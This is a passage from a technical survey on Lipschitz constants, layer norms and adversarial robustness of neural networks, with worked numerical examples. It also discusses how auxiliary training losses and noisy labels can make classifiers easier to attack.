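A similar compensation is possible between layers. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used it in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* to make published models harder to fine-tune for harmful uses, a purpose unrelated to adversarial examples. Their method multiplies the largest singular values of a weight matrix by a factor α and inserts an extra linear layer that undoes the change. The model's outputs stay the same, but the curvature of its loss with respect to the weights increases, so fine-tuning has to take smaller steps.

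A layer whose weight matrix W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 2 and 1, so its spectral norm is 2. Multiplying only the larger singular value by 10 gives a matrix with rows (20, 0) and (0, 1). The compensating layer has rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 1). Together, the two matrices map every input to the same output as W alone. For example, the input (1, 1) becomes (20, 1) after the first matrix and (2, 1) after the second.

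The two layers now have spectral norms of 20 and 1, so the product bound has risen from 2 to 20, although the function's constant is still 2. The bound rises because the compensating layer shrinks one direction and leaves the other unchanged, so its norm is 1. If α multiplied both singular values, the compensating layer would shrink both directions by a factor of 10, its norm would be 0.1, and the product would stay at 2.

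The method also works for non-diagonal matrices. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes and another rotation or reflection. Rosati and colleagues change only the stretch, then reverse that change in the rotated axes. They report that applying the method to ten layers of the language model GPT-OSS-20b takes less than 15 seconds.

This construction is an objection to the product bound, but only a weak one to the Lipschitz constant itself, since every constant of the function, global or local, stays the same. No activation separates the two layers here, so multiplying their matrices recovers W and corrects the bound. Ordinary networks have activations between layers, so the correction is not as easy when one layer stretches what the next one shrinks. A rise in the spectral norm of an encoder layer is therefore not enough to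 show that the classifier has become steeper.

### Layer norms in robust networks

Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, split the usual argument into three steps: large layer norms supposedly give the network a large global constant, which leads to large local constants near the images, which make the output change sharply enough to flip predictions. They showed that the first two steps can fail.

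On the first step, they proved that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of zero. A simple example has two layers of one unit each. The first layer multiplies its input by 1,000 and replaces negative results with zero, so its output is never negative. The second multiplies that output by −1,000 and again replaces negative results with zero, so the network's output is zero for every input, although the product bound is one million.

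On the second step, they proved that a network can classify every input correctly under every attack of size ε and still have an arbitrarily large global constant. Like the proof by Yang and colleagues, theirs assumes a gap between classes, here of more than 2ε. The constant can be this large because the function can be arbitrarily steep inside the gaps.

Liang and Huang's theorem goes beyond the rescaling argument. The classifier in their proof outputs a single number and predicts the label nearest to it, so multiplying the output by 10 would change the predictions. But the theorem does not show whether training finds such a network, and it does not concern steepness near the inputs. Liang and Huang conclude that the local constant is what matters, which agrees with Hein and Andriushchenko.

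They also tested whether smaller layer norms improve robustness in practice, using four image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They tried ordinary weight decay, singular value clipping, which caps every singular value at a limit, and their own method, norm decay, which adds the l1 or l∞ norms of the layers to the loss. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at an l∞ perturbation size of only 1/255, because at 4/255 and 8/255 it was practically zero for all four networks. The table shows robust accuracy with no penalty, with each penalty at its strongest setting, and with the best combination of penalty and setting.

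| Network | No penalty | Weight decay | Singular value clipping | l1 norm decay | l∞ norm decay | Best with any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 24.5% | 20.0% | 43.2% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 33.6% | 28.6% | 38.2% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 29.2% | 23.2% | 34.3% |

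At its strongest setting, every penalty lowered the robust accuracy of every network. Liang and Huang describe the harm as slight, but ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell from 37.0% to 20.0% under l∞ norm decay. Of the 48 combinations of network, penalty and milder setting, 22 raised robust accuracy, and clipping the singular values at 1.5 raised ResNet-18's to 43.2%. None of the settings helped RegNetX-200MF. Smaller norms therefore did not reliably improve robustness in these tests, though the results don't show that they generally harm it.

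Liang and Huang suggest that a network with restricted weights may have to become steeper around the images to stay accurate. They did not test this directly, because they compared layer norms rather than local constants. Normalisation may also contribute. The standard ResNet-18 rescales each convolution's output to a fixed spread, which cancels any overall shrinking of that convolution's weights, so the layer norms can fall without the function becoming flatter.

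They then trained the four architectures by three methods that use attacked images: TRADES, adversarial training with PGD, and adversarial logit pairing, which pulls together the logits of an image and its attacked version. The resulting networks were much more robust at 8/255 than ordinary ones, yet their l∞ layer norms were similar or larger. The norms of the robust ResNet and SENet were especially large.

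Yang and colleagues had found that adversarial training greatly reduces the local constant. Both findings can be true if adversarial training makes the function flat around the images without making the layers small. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, penalising each layer's spectral norm hardly changed the stretching around the images, which fits this explanation.

Liang and Huang also cite a 2019 network by Li and colleagues that keeps the l2 norm of every layer at or below 1. Under AutoAttack with an l∞ size of 8/255, its best CIFAR-10 version had 8.4% robust accuracy, while the best models of the time reached 59.5%. This is a harsh test of an l2 constraint, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an l∞ change of 8/255 can therefore have an l2 size of up to 1.74. A small l2 constant gives little protection at that distance unless the margins are large.

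### What limits on the layers prevent

Limiting layer norms also restricts which functions a network can compute. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, by Huster, Chiang and Chadha, measures this restriction by how much the slope of one of the network's scores can change along a straight line through the input space, with distance measured in the l∞ norm. The measure is the sum of all the absolute changes in slope, plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends of the line. In a ReLU network whose l∞ layer norms have the product k, this total is at most 2k.

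The slope of |x| changes once, from −1 to 1, which is a change of 2. The slopes at the ends add another 2, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2. No ReLU network can therefore represent |x| with a product bound below 2, although the function's Lipschitz constant is 1.

The gap grows with every bend. A zigzag line with ten corners and slopes alternating between 1 and −1 has a constant of 1, but its total is 22, so the bound must be at least 11. The sine function also has a constant of 1, but it bends endlessly, so no network with a finite product bound can approximate it closely along the whole number line. A penalty on the product bound therefore discourages bends as well as steepness, and a classifier needs bends wherever regions of different classes alternate.

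To look for the practical effect, Huster and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST, adding a penalty on the product of the norms of its two layers. They certified its predictions using a separate constant for each pair of classes. The penalty increased the distances at which they could certify predictions. But as they strengthened it, accuracy on ordinary images fell and the certified distances eventually stopped growing.

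The same happened on the training images, which suggests that the restricted networks were too inflexible to fit the data. Adding layers helped only slightly with the l2 penalty, and the l∞ penalty made deeper networks hard to train.

Huster and colleagues' own theory implies that much more robust classifiers exist. Like Yang and colleagues, they prove that a function can resist every change smaller than half the distance between classes. They report that 95% of MNIST images are at least 4.06 away, in l2 distance, from the nearest image of another class, and that the figure for CIFAR-10 is 4.58. A classifier could in principle have a certified radius of about 2 for those images, far more than their networks achieved. They add that the function in their proof would probably generalise badly to new images.

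They attribute much of the shortfall to how the bound is calculated. An alternative bound treats two layers together. Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. For each combination of units that are on, the two layers reduce to a single matrix, and the largest norm among these matrices is a valid bound.

The usual network for |x| has one unit for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. With one unit on, the slope is 1 or −1, and with both on, the slopes cancel. The largest absolute slope is 1, so the bound equals the Lipschitz constant of |x|. On MNIST, penalising this bound gave better certificates than penalising the product of the layer norms, and the resulting network had more bends than the product bound would have allowed. The bound is still too high for some functions, because it includes combinations of units that no input can turn on together.

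Limiting each layer separately is even stricter than limiting the product. Couellan (2019), in *The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks*, illustrates this with a two-weight network. The weights 4 and 0.25 have a product of 1, so a limit of 1 on the product allows them, but a limit of 1 on each weight does not.

Couellan also trained small networks to predict Boston house prices and added random noise to the test inputs. A penalty on the product gave lower errors than a penalty on each layer, and a cap on the size of the weights gave the highest errors of the three. Yet the capped network had the lowest product bound, 7.66, compared with 12.31 for the network with the product penalty. The experiment used one small dataset and random noise rather than adversarial attacks, so it is weak evidence about image classifiers.

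### A steeper network with higher robust accuracy

The objections to layer norms and global constants do not apply to the local constant, but *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence against relying on the local constant too. Its method, AFA, trains the layers before the last one to keep the features of each class close together and away from those of other classes, even for images that an attacker has changed. Adversarial training then sets the weights of the last layer.

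Park and colleagues tested networks trained with several methods. They searched an l∞ ball of size 8/255 around each image for the point where the network's output changed most relative to the change in the input. They reported the largest ratio from ten runs as the local constant, along with the accuracy at the points they found. The table combines these figures for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with their results for ordinary images and AutoAttack.

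| Training method | Measured constant | Accuracy at the steepest points | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2687 | 29.56% | 75.05% | 0.02% |
| SupCon | 0.4878 | 48.90% | 65.99% | 0.08% |
| Adversarial training | 0.0493 | 45.90% | 57.69% | 14.57% |
| AdvCL | 0.0263 | 49.33% | 58.40% | 16.83% |
| AFA | 0.0623 | 53.33% | 66.14% | 19.02% |

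SupCon uses only unattacked images to group the features of each class. AdvCL trains on attacked images but learns its features without the true class labels.

AFA had the highest accuracy at the steepest points and under AutoAttack, but its constant was larger than adversarial training's and more than twice AdvCL's. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, AFA had both the smallest constant, 0.0036, and the highest accuracy at the steepest points, 76.59%.

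Accuracy at the steepest points does not measure robust accuracy, because the search for those points maximises the change in the output, not the chance of an error. SupCon reached 48.90% at those points but almost zero under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack results are better evidence for the sceptics, though part of AFA's lead there comes from its higher accuracy on ordinary images. Of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, about 29% survived AutoAttack for both AFA and AdvCL. AFA's predictions were therefore about as stable as AdvCL's, although its constant was 2.4 times as large.

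A difference in margins could explain this. Park and colleagues argue that grouping the features by class widens the margin at the last layer, and wider margins can make up for a steeper function. They did not report the ratio of margin to constant, so the figures cannot confirm this explanation, but they do show that even the local constant is a poor guide to robustness on its own. The gap between ordinary and adversarially trained networks remains large, as it did in the measurements of Yang and colleagues.

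### Errors from too little sensitivity

A low constant can also be a fault. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a small change alters an image's true class but not the classifier's prediction. If someone changes a few strokes so that people read a 3 as an 8, a classifier that still predicts 3 is wrong because it reacted too little.

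Tramèr and colleagues found such changes for leading models, including some with certified robustness. The changes were within the certified range, but human labellers assigned the altered images to a different class, so the certificates guaranteed wrong answers. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models worse on these ones. Their theoretical explanation is that standard datasets contain overly robust features that predict the class, so a classifier can rely on them and ignore changes that matter to people.

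The definition of the constant shows where the conflict arises. Suppose an image of a 3 has a margin of m₁ over the class 8, and an altered version at distance D, which people read as an 8, has a margin of m₂ in the other direction. To get both right, the difference between the two logits must fall by m₁ + m₂ over the distance D. Its constant L is therefore at least (m₁ + m₂) / D, which rearranges to

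m₁/L + m₂/L ≤ D.

If the network classifies both the 3 and the 8 correctly, their certified radii cannot add up to more than D, the distance between the two images. The certified radius around the 3 can reach D only if the network misclassifies the 8.

This limits what the measured distances between classes can show. Yang and colleagues compared only images in the datasets, and an altered image outside them can lie much closer to another class. Liang and Huang defend the assumption in their proof by calling an attack size reasonable only if people would give every image within that distance the same label. By that standard, some of the sizes for which researchers have certified models are too large. Galloway and colleagues had already run into this problem with 3s and 7s. At a size of 0.25, their attacked images were ambiguous even to people, and they warned that adversarial training could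 use images that belong to the other class.

A network can be too sensitive to some changes in its input and not sensitive enough to others. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains this with a linear map. The map's largest singular value limits how much a small change in the input can alter the output, while its smallest singular value and its null space determine which changes have little or no effect. The two are independent. For example, the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 0) multiplies changes in the first coordinate by 10 and ignores changes in the second. Reducing the 10 to 1 makes the map less sensitive to the first coordinate, but the output still does not depend on the second.

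The right amount of sensitivity therefore depends on how far an image is from the nearest one with a different true class. This doesn't make a steep function safer against ordinary attacks, and the objection doesn't apply to attacks too small to change the true class.

### The claim that survives

The first claim holds in a narrower form, for a correctly classified input, a stated norm and an attack too small to change the true class. The certified radius shrinks if, for the rival class that is easiest to reach, training raises the local Lipschitz constant of the logit difference by a larger factor than it raises the margin.

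If the logit differences are linear throughout the ball of permitted changes, and the decision boundary lies inside that ball, then the certified radius (the ratio of margin to constant) is the exact distance to the boundary, as it is for a linear classifier. A lower ratio then weakens the guarantee and also reduces the size of the change an attack needs. Roth and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks are nearly linear, so the ratio should be a fair estimate of the real distance in those networks.

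Similarly, if an auxiliary loss doubles both the local Lipschitz constants of the logit differences and the margins, the certified radii stay the same.

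## How an added loss can raise the constant through shared weights

An auxiliary loss can raise the encoder's Lipschitz constant, and a two-input network is enough to prove this. It is harder to say when the classifier's certified radius also shrinks, because that depends on how the classification head uses the stretched features. An added loss could make the encoder steeper by requiring it to separate nearby inputs, by steering training towards larger weights, or by setting noisy targets that a network with too few parameters can fit only with a steep function.

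### Inputs that lie close together

Suppose an auxiliary task needs outputs that differ by at least D for two inputs, u and v, that are a distance d apart. If the shared encoder e has the constant Lₑ and the auxiliary head a has the constant H, then

D ≤ ‖a(e(u)) − a(e(v))‖ ≤ H × ‖e(u) − e(v)‖ ≤ H × Lₑ × d.

Dividing by d × H gives a lower bound on the encoder's constant:

Lₑ ≥ D / (d × H).

For example, if the outputs must differ by 2 for inputs 0.1 apart and the head has a constant of 1, the encoder's constant is at least 20. The argument relies only on the rule for composed functions, which Luo and colleagues prove for every lp norm, so it works for l∞ as well as l2. The same bound applies to the encoder's local constant in any ball that contains both inputs.

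In a regression task, the targets determine D, but in two-way classification D depends on how confident the network becomes. Going from 90% confidence in one answer to 90% confidence in the other changes the logit difference by 2 × ln 9, or about 4.4, which would raise the bound in the example to 44. Cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence in the correct answer rises, so D can keep growing as long as training continues.

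Tasks that depend on fine detail require the steepest functions. If the target is a sine wave with amplitude 1 that repeats every 0.1 units of input, its slope reaches 2π/0.1, or about 63. In experiments in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, networks trained on high-frequency data tended to have larger constants. Those networks had no auxiliary loss, so the result supports the link between detail and steepness but not the claim about shared weights.

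The encoder does not always have to become steeper. The auxiliary head can be steep instead. With H = 20, the bound on the encoder in the example falls to 1, and deleting the head before deployment removes its steepness too. If λ is small, the network may leave the auxiliary task partly unsolved. If each of the two outputs missed its target by 0.5 towards the other target, D would fall from 2 to 1. An encoder that the main loss has already made steeper than the bound does not need to change at all.

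### A two-feature example

Consider a classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. In class A, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.05. In class B, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −0.05. Either feature is enough to tell the classes apart, but an attacker has to change x₁ by more than 1 to reverse its sign and x₂ by only slightly more than 0.05.

If the encoder passes both features on unchanged, the linear head with the widest margin relies almost entirely on x₁. Its decision boundary lies halfway between the classes, and its certified radius equals the distance to that boundary, about 1.

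An auxiliary task then trains the same encoder to predict the sign of x₂, with targets of 1 and −1. Its training data also include inputs such as (1, −0.05), where the two features disagree. Without these inputs, the encoder could solve the task using x₁ and would not need to become steeper. Because the data include them, inputs 0.1 apart must produce outputs 2 apart, so if the auxiliary head's constant is 1, the encoder's constant must be at least 20. An encoder with the output (x₁, 20x₂) has a constant of exactly 20.

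The encoder now maps the classes to (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The max-margin head gives both features equal weight, so the classifier's score is x₁ + 20x₂. An input in class A has a score of 2, and the gradient's length is √(1² + 20²), or about 20.02. The certified radius is therefore 2/20.02, or about 0.1. Moving the input to the nearest point on the boundary, about (0.995, −0.05), leaves x₁ almost unchanged and reverses the sign of x₂.

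The auxiliary loss multiplied the Lipschitz constant of the logit difference by about 20 but only doubled the margin, so the radius fell by a factor of about ten. A head that ignores the second feature avoids this. The table shows results for heads that weight the first feature by 1 and the second by at most 1.

| Weight on the stretched feature | Margin | Constant of the logit difference | Certified radius |
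|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 2.24 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 10.05 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 20.02 | 0.10 |

The encoder's constant is 20 in every row, so a steeper encoder need not make the classifier less robust. But this requires the head to give the stretched feature almost no weight. A tenth of the first feature's weight is enough to halve the radius.

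Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the head in the top row. When a linear head can separate the classes, gradient descent with cross-entropy gradually turns it towards the max-margin solution. A penalty on the head's weights has a similar effect. To give class A a score of 1, a head that reads only x₁ needs a weight vector of length 1, while one that uses both features equally needs weights of 0.5 and 0.5, with a length of only 0.71. Stretching a feature lets the head produce the same score with a smaller weight on that feature.

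All the heads in the table classify ordinary inputs perfectly, so a test without attacks could not distinguish them. Sanyal and colleagues argue more generally in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) that the choice of representation can affect accuracy under attack even when it doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary test inputs.

The example makes the strong assumption that the auxiliary head's constant is fixed at 1. Suppose instead that the head multiplies the second feature by a weight b and the encoder multiplies x₂ by s, both starting at 1. The auxiliary task is solved when b × s = 20. Under gradient descent with very small steps, b and s grow equally, so each ends at √20, or about 4.47. If the main loss does not change the encoder, the encoder's constant is then 4.47 instead of 20, and the max-margin classification head has a radius of 0.74 instead of 0.1. How much the auxiliary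 loss weakens the classifier therefore depends on how the encoder and the auxiliary head split the required scaling.

Which feature the encoder stretches also matters. An auxiliary task that led to the output (20x₁, x₂) would also give the encoder a constant of 20. But the margin would grow by the same factor as the Lipschitz constant of the logit difference, so the max-margin head would keep a radius of about 1.

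### The effect of a single training step

The separation bound applies to an encoder that has learned the auxiliary task. During training, the individual steps of gradient descent determine whether an auxiliary loss raises or lowers a layer's norm.

Let W be the weight matrix of an encoder layer, v the unit vector that W stretches the most, and u the unit vector in the direction of Wv, so that Wv = ‖W‖u. A step of size h subtracts h × (G_main + λG_aux) from W, where G_main and G_aux are the gradients of the two losses with respect to W. As long as no other singular value equals the largest, a small step changes the largest by about

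−h × (uᵀG_main v + λ × uᵀG_aux v).

Each product uᵀGv is the projection of the gradient onto the direction in which the layer stretches most. Reducing the loss shrinks the norm when this projection is positive and enlarges it when the projection is negative.

Suppose the main loss has a projection of 0.2 and the auxiliary loss one of −0.5, with λ = 1 and h = 0.1. The main loss alone would reduce the norm by 0.02. With the auxiliary loss added, the norm changes by −0.1 × (0.2 − 0.5), an increase of 0.03. The norm grows only if λ is above 0.4, and at λ = 0.2 it still falls by 0.01. If the auxiliary projection were positive, the auxiliary loss would help shrink the norm.

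The norm grows by at least as much as the formula estimates. After the step, the component of the stretched vector along u is exactly ‖W‖ plus the estimated change, and the new norm cannot be smaller than this component. The norm in the example therefore rises by at least 0.03.

In the two-feature network, suppose the encoder multiplies x₂ by s, which starts at 1, the auxiliary head's constant stays at 1, and the auxiliary loss is the squared error. With λ = 1 and h = 0.1, the auxiliary loss raises s by 0.0095 in the first step. The steps get smaller as the error shrinks, and s takes about 1,400 steps to get halfway from 1 to 20. If the main loss has little effect on s, a short training run would leave the encoder's constant far below its eventual value.

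A layer's norm can grow without the function becoming steeper. The same calculation would come closer to the local constant if it were applied to the encoder's Jacobian at a particular image, using the Jacobian's singular vectors and the change that the step makes to it. But a step changes every layer at once, so the calculation has to include all of them.

### Gradient noise and curvature

Training usually computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise to every step. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, by Róisín Luo, models how the product bound changes during training by treating the weights as following a path with a steady drift and random disturbances. The drift in a layer's norm comes from the projection of the average gradient, as in the formula for a single step. Noise in that projection makes the norm fluctuate. The noise also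 affects the norm in a way that does not average out, because the spectral norm is a curved function of the weights.

For example, suppose a matrix W has rows (2, s) and (0, 1), where noise makes s either 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The average of the two possible matrices has a norm of 2, but each matrix has a norm of about 2.003. The noise increases the norm in both cases, even though it averages to zero.

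The effect is stronger when the two largest singular values are close together, because the noise can then easily mix the most stretched direction with another that the layer stretches almost as much. If the bottom row has 1.9 instead of 1, the norm rises from 2 to about 2.021, more than six times the earlier increase.

Luo tested the model on a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 39,000 steps with a batch size of 256. The predicted product bound closely matched the observed one, including in networks trained with dropout, weight decay or adversarial training. The model's inputs include gradients recorded during the same training run, so its prediction isn't an independent forecast.

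In a much longer run on CIFAR-10, of 344,370 steps, the average gradient was the main influence on the product bound. The curvature effect was typically about a tenth as large, but it was always positive and its contributions accumulated. By the end, the network classified 99.996% of the training images correctly but only 68.54% of the test images, and the bound was still slowly rising.

Luo argues that the expected bound grows without limit once the loss is close to zero, because the average gradient almost disappears while the curvature effect remains positive. But a positive growth rate does not guarantee unlimited growth, since the rate could fall fast enough to keep the total increase finite. The experiment shows continued growth over a long but limited period, and it tracks only the product bound, not how much the network stretches small changes around images.

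Luo does not study auxiliary losses, but in the model they might matter because they add their own gradient noise to the encoder. If this noise is independent of the main loss's noise, the total variance is the main loss's variance plus λ² times the auxiliary loss's variance. The curvature effect then becomes stronger even if the auxiliary loss's average gradient has no projection onto the most stretched direction. If both losses use the same batch, however, their noise may be correlated and partly cancel, so whether an auxiliary loss increases the total noise has to be measured.

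Several of Luo's other results bear on how to compare networks with and without an auxiliary loss:

- The product bound is large from the start. Under a common rule for choosing the initial weights, a large square layer starts with a spectral norm of about 2.83, so five such layers have a product bound of about 181 before any training.
- The order of the batches made little difference. Five runs with the same starting weights but different batch orders had almost the same bound throughout.
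- Larger gradients led to larger bounds. In a three-layer network trained on MNIST, scaling the gradients down lowered the bound, whether or not Luo also added noise to them.

The last of these results suggests that a rise in the constant could come from larger training steps rather than from anything specific to the auxiliary task. If the auxiliary and main gradients point in similar directions, adding the auxiliary loss makes each step larger, much as a higher learning rate would.

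### Noisy targets and the number of parameters

A network with few parameters may have to become steep to fit its training data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a theorem of this kind for functions with a single numerical output. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions and p the number of parameters. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain random noise with an average variance of σ². If a function's mean squared training error is below σ² by at least γ, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its global l2 constant satisfies

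L ≥ (γ/σ) × √(nd/p).

When a network with p parameters fits n noisy training labels more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least on the order of √(nd/p), where d is the input dimension. This holds with high probability over the choice of training data, however the network was trained. For n = 10,000 and d = 100, the square root is 10 with 10,000 parameters and 1 with a million. A smooth fit therefore takes roughly n × d parameters, although roughly n are enough to fit the labels.

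The theorem has these assumptions:

- The network's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do.
- The labels contain noise that the inputs cannot predict.
- The training error is below the level of that noise.

Isoperimetry means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The probability that an L-Lipschitz function differs from its average by t or more is at most 2 × exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c is a constant of the distribution. With d = 784 and L = c = 1, the probability of a difference of 0.2 or more is less than one in a million. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and suitably scaled Gaussian inputs both have this property.

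The proof is easiest to follow for labels that are randomly 1 or −1 and a function that fits them all exactly. If a function f is chosen before seeing the data, its average value is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so by isoperimetry f takes that value with probability roughly exp(−d/L²). About half the data points have that label, so the probability that f fits all n labels is roughly exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

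For a collection of N functions, the probability that at least one fits the data is at most N times the bound for a single function. A network can represent infinitely many functions, but those with similar parameters behave almost identically, so a finite collection with log N of roughly p can approximate them all. The bound then becomes roughly exp(p − nd/L²), which is negligible if L is much smaller than √(nd/p). For labels that are only partly random, Bubeck and Sellke use the fact that a function must match some of the noise to get its error below the noise level.

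The theorem is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart, so a function can place a smooth bump of the right height at each training point without any bump reaching another training point. For n training points in d dimensions, the function needs n × (d + 1) parameters to store the points and labels, and its Lipschitz constant stays bounded as n and d grow.

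### What the law implies for real networks

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, calling the comparison highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so if its effective dimension is between 15 and 150, n × d is between about one million and ten million. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at roughly three million. The law comes closer to these numbers than the old rule of one parameter per example. But the experiments measured accuracy on test images under l∞ attacks, while the theorem concerns training error and the l2 constant.

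The required number of parameters depends heavily on the isoperimetry assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops it and obtains a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order √(n/p). For n = p = 10,000 and d = 100, this gives 1 instead of 10. Without the assumption, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for a smooth fit.

The law also concerns only the global constant. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the training data and still have an extremely small average squared gradient. Such a function is almost flat at typical inputs and steep only in rare places. So the law alone doesn't show that a network is steep near the images that matter, and it gives no certified radius for any of them.

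Stopping training once the error reaches the noise level can avoid the law's conclusion, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments that support early stopping for this reason. Training a large network and then compressing its function into a small one does not avoid it, because the small network still has too few parameters.

### Memorising wrong labels

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal and colleagues study how noisy labels affect adversarial vulnerability without using the global Lipschitz constant. They give conditions on the data under which any classifier that perfectly fits noisy training labels is vulnerable to attack. In benign overfitting, a network memorises noisy labels but still classifies new inputs well.

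A single wrong label can create adversarial examples while leaving ordinary accuracy high. Suppose one image of a cat is labelled "dog", and a correctly labelled image of a cat lies 0.2 away. A network that fits both with a margin of 1 must change the difference between the two logits by 2 over this distance, so the Lipschitz constant of that difference is at least 10. If the attack size is 0.2, the mislabelled image is an adversarial example for every correctly classified cat image within that distance. The region around it that the network classifies as "dog" may be so small that almost no test images fall inside, so ordinary accuracy stays high. With enough such regions, however, many test images lie close to one.

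Sanyal and colleagues also construct data for which a classifier's robustness depends on the representation. With one representation, a classifier leaves some training labels unfitted but is accurate on both ordinary and attacked test inputs. With another, it fits every label and remains accurate on ordinary inputs, but does badly under attack. For these data, any classifier with no training error must have low robust accuracy. They test these ideas on synthetic data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

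*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens their theorem and shows that the type of function a network tends to learn can make the harm much worse. In its experiments, natural label noise damaged robustness less than labels changed uniformly at random, so random changes may overstate the harm from errors in real datasets.

Label noise does not always raise the constant. Luo trained a three-layer network on MNIST with between 0% and 100% of the labels randomly corrupted, and the product bound fell steadily as the noise increased. Luo attributes this to the gradients from random labels cancelling on average, which weakens the total gradient and slows the growth of the weights. The gradients stop cancelling once a network starts to memorise individual wrong labels, because each label is fixed and keeps pushing the weights in the same direction. Noise could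 therefore slow the growth of the constant early in training and speed it up later, when the network fits the noise, though Luo's experiment does not test this.

### From noisy labels to auxiliary targets

A large constant on the training data still has to be connected to errors on new inputs under attack, which Bubeck and Sellke called a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up this problem for squared error. Let R be the mean squared error on unattacked training inputs, and let ρ be the l2 size of the attack. An L-Lipschitz function can change by at most Lρ under attack, so its training error under attack is at most (√R + Lρ)². On new data, no function can have an expected error below the noise variance σ². The gap between the two errors under attack is therefore at least

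σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.3², or 0.16, so a function that has fitted noise will look more robust on its training data than on new data. If Lρ rises to 0.3, the guaranteed gap falls to zero. This does not make the steeper function safer, since its training error under attack may have risen to match its error on new data.

More and colleagues use this gap to derive lower bounds on the constant. For all bounded functions with a given constant, the lower bound grows like n^(1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. This is the same rate as in earlier work without attacks. For functions with small errors, the bound also depends on the attack size and on √(r/n), where r limits the average squared loss. The first rate is very weak for images, since n^(1/d) is only about 1.01 with 60,000 examples and 784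 dimensions. The paper connects the law to errors under attack mathematically, but it doesn't show that raising a classifier's constant lowers its robust accuracy.

None of these theorems covers a second loss on a shared encoder, but the law of robustness still applies to the auxiliary branch a(e(x)) if the branch meets its assumptions. Here p is the number of parameters in the encoder and auxiliary head together. The auxiliary targets must contain noise, and the branch must fit them with error below the noise level. Depth measurements from an unreliable sensor could contain such noise, but targets determined exactly by the input, such as the sign of x₂ in the two-feature example, do not.

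If the law implies a constant of at least 10 for the auxiliary branch, and the auxiliary head has a constant of 2, then the encoder's constant is at least 5 by the composition rule. This bound on the encoder is an inference from Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, not something they proved. It does not extend to the classifier h(e(x)), because the theorem bounds the function that fits the noisy targets, and the classifier fits other labels through another head. That head can ignore the features that store the auxiliary noise, just as a head that uses only x₁ ignores the stretched x₂.

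The law has no term for parameters that two tasks share, so it does not imply that memorising auxiliary noise uses up parameters the classifier needs to stay smooth. An auxiliary task might take capacity away from the main task, or it might train the encoder to produce features that both tasks can use.

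## Added objectives reported to weaken robustness

Several experiments have found that networks become easier to attack when training adds another objective to ordinary classification. These objectives include learning without labels, treating groups of people equally, planting a hidden trigger and solving several vision tasks at once. Most of these studies attacked the networks but did not measure a Lipschitz constant, so a steeper function is only one possible cause of the lost robustness.

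### Contrastive pretraining

Contrastive self-supervised learning trains an encoder on images without labels. For each image x, it makes a second version x⁺ by random alterations, such as changes in brightness and contrast. The encoder f turns every image into a vector of length 1, which is a point on a sphere. The loss is low when x and x⁺ land close together and the other images in the batch land far away:

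loss = −log( s(x, x⁺) / (s(x, x⁺) + the sum of s(x, xᵢ) over the other images xᵢ) ).

Here s(x, y) = exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ), where · is the dot product and τ is a positive constant.

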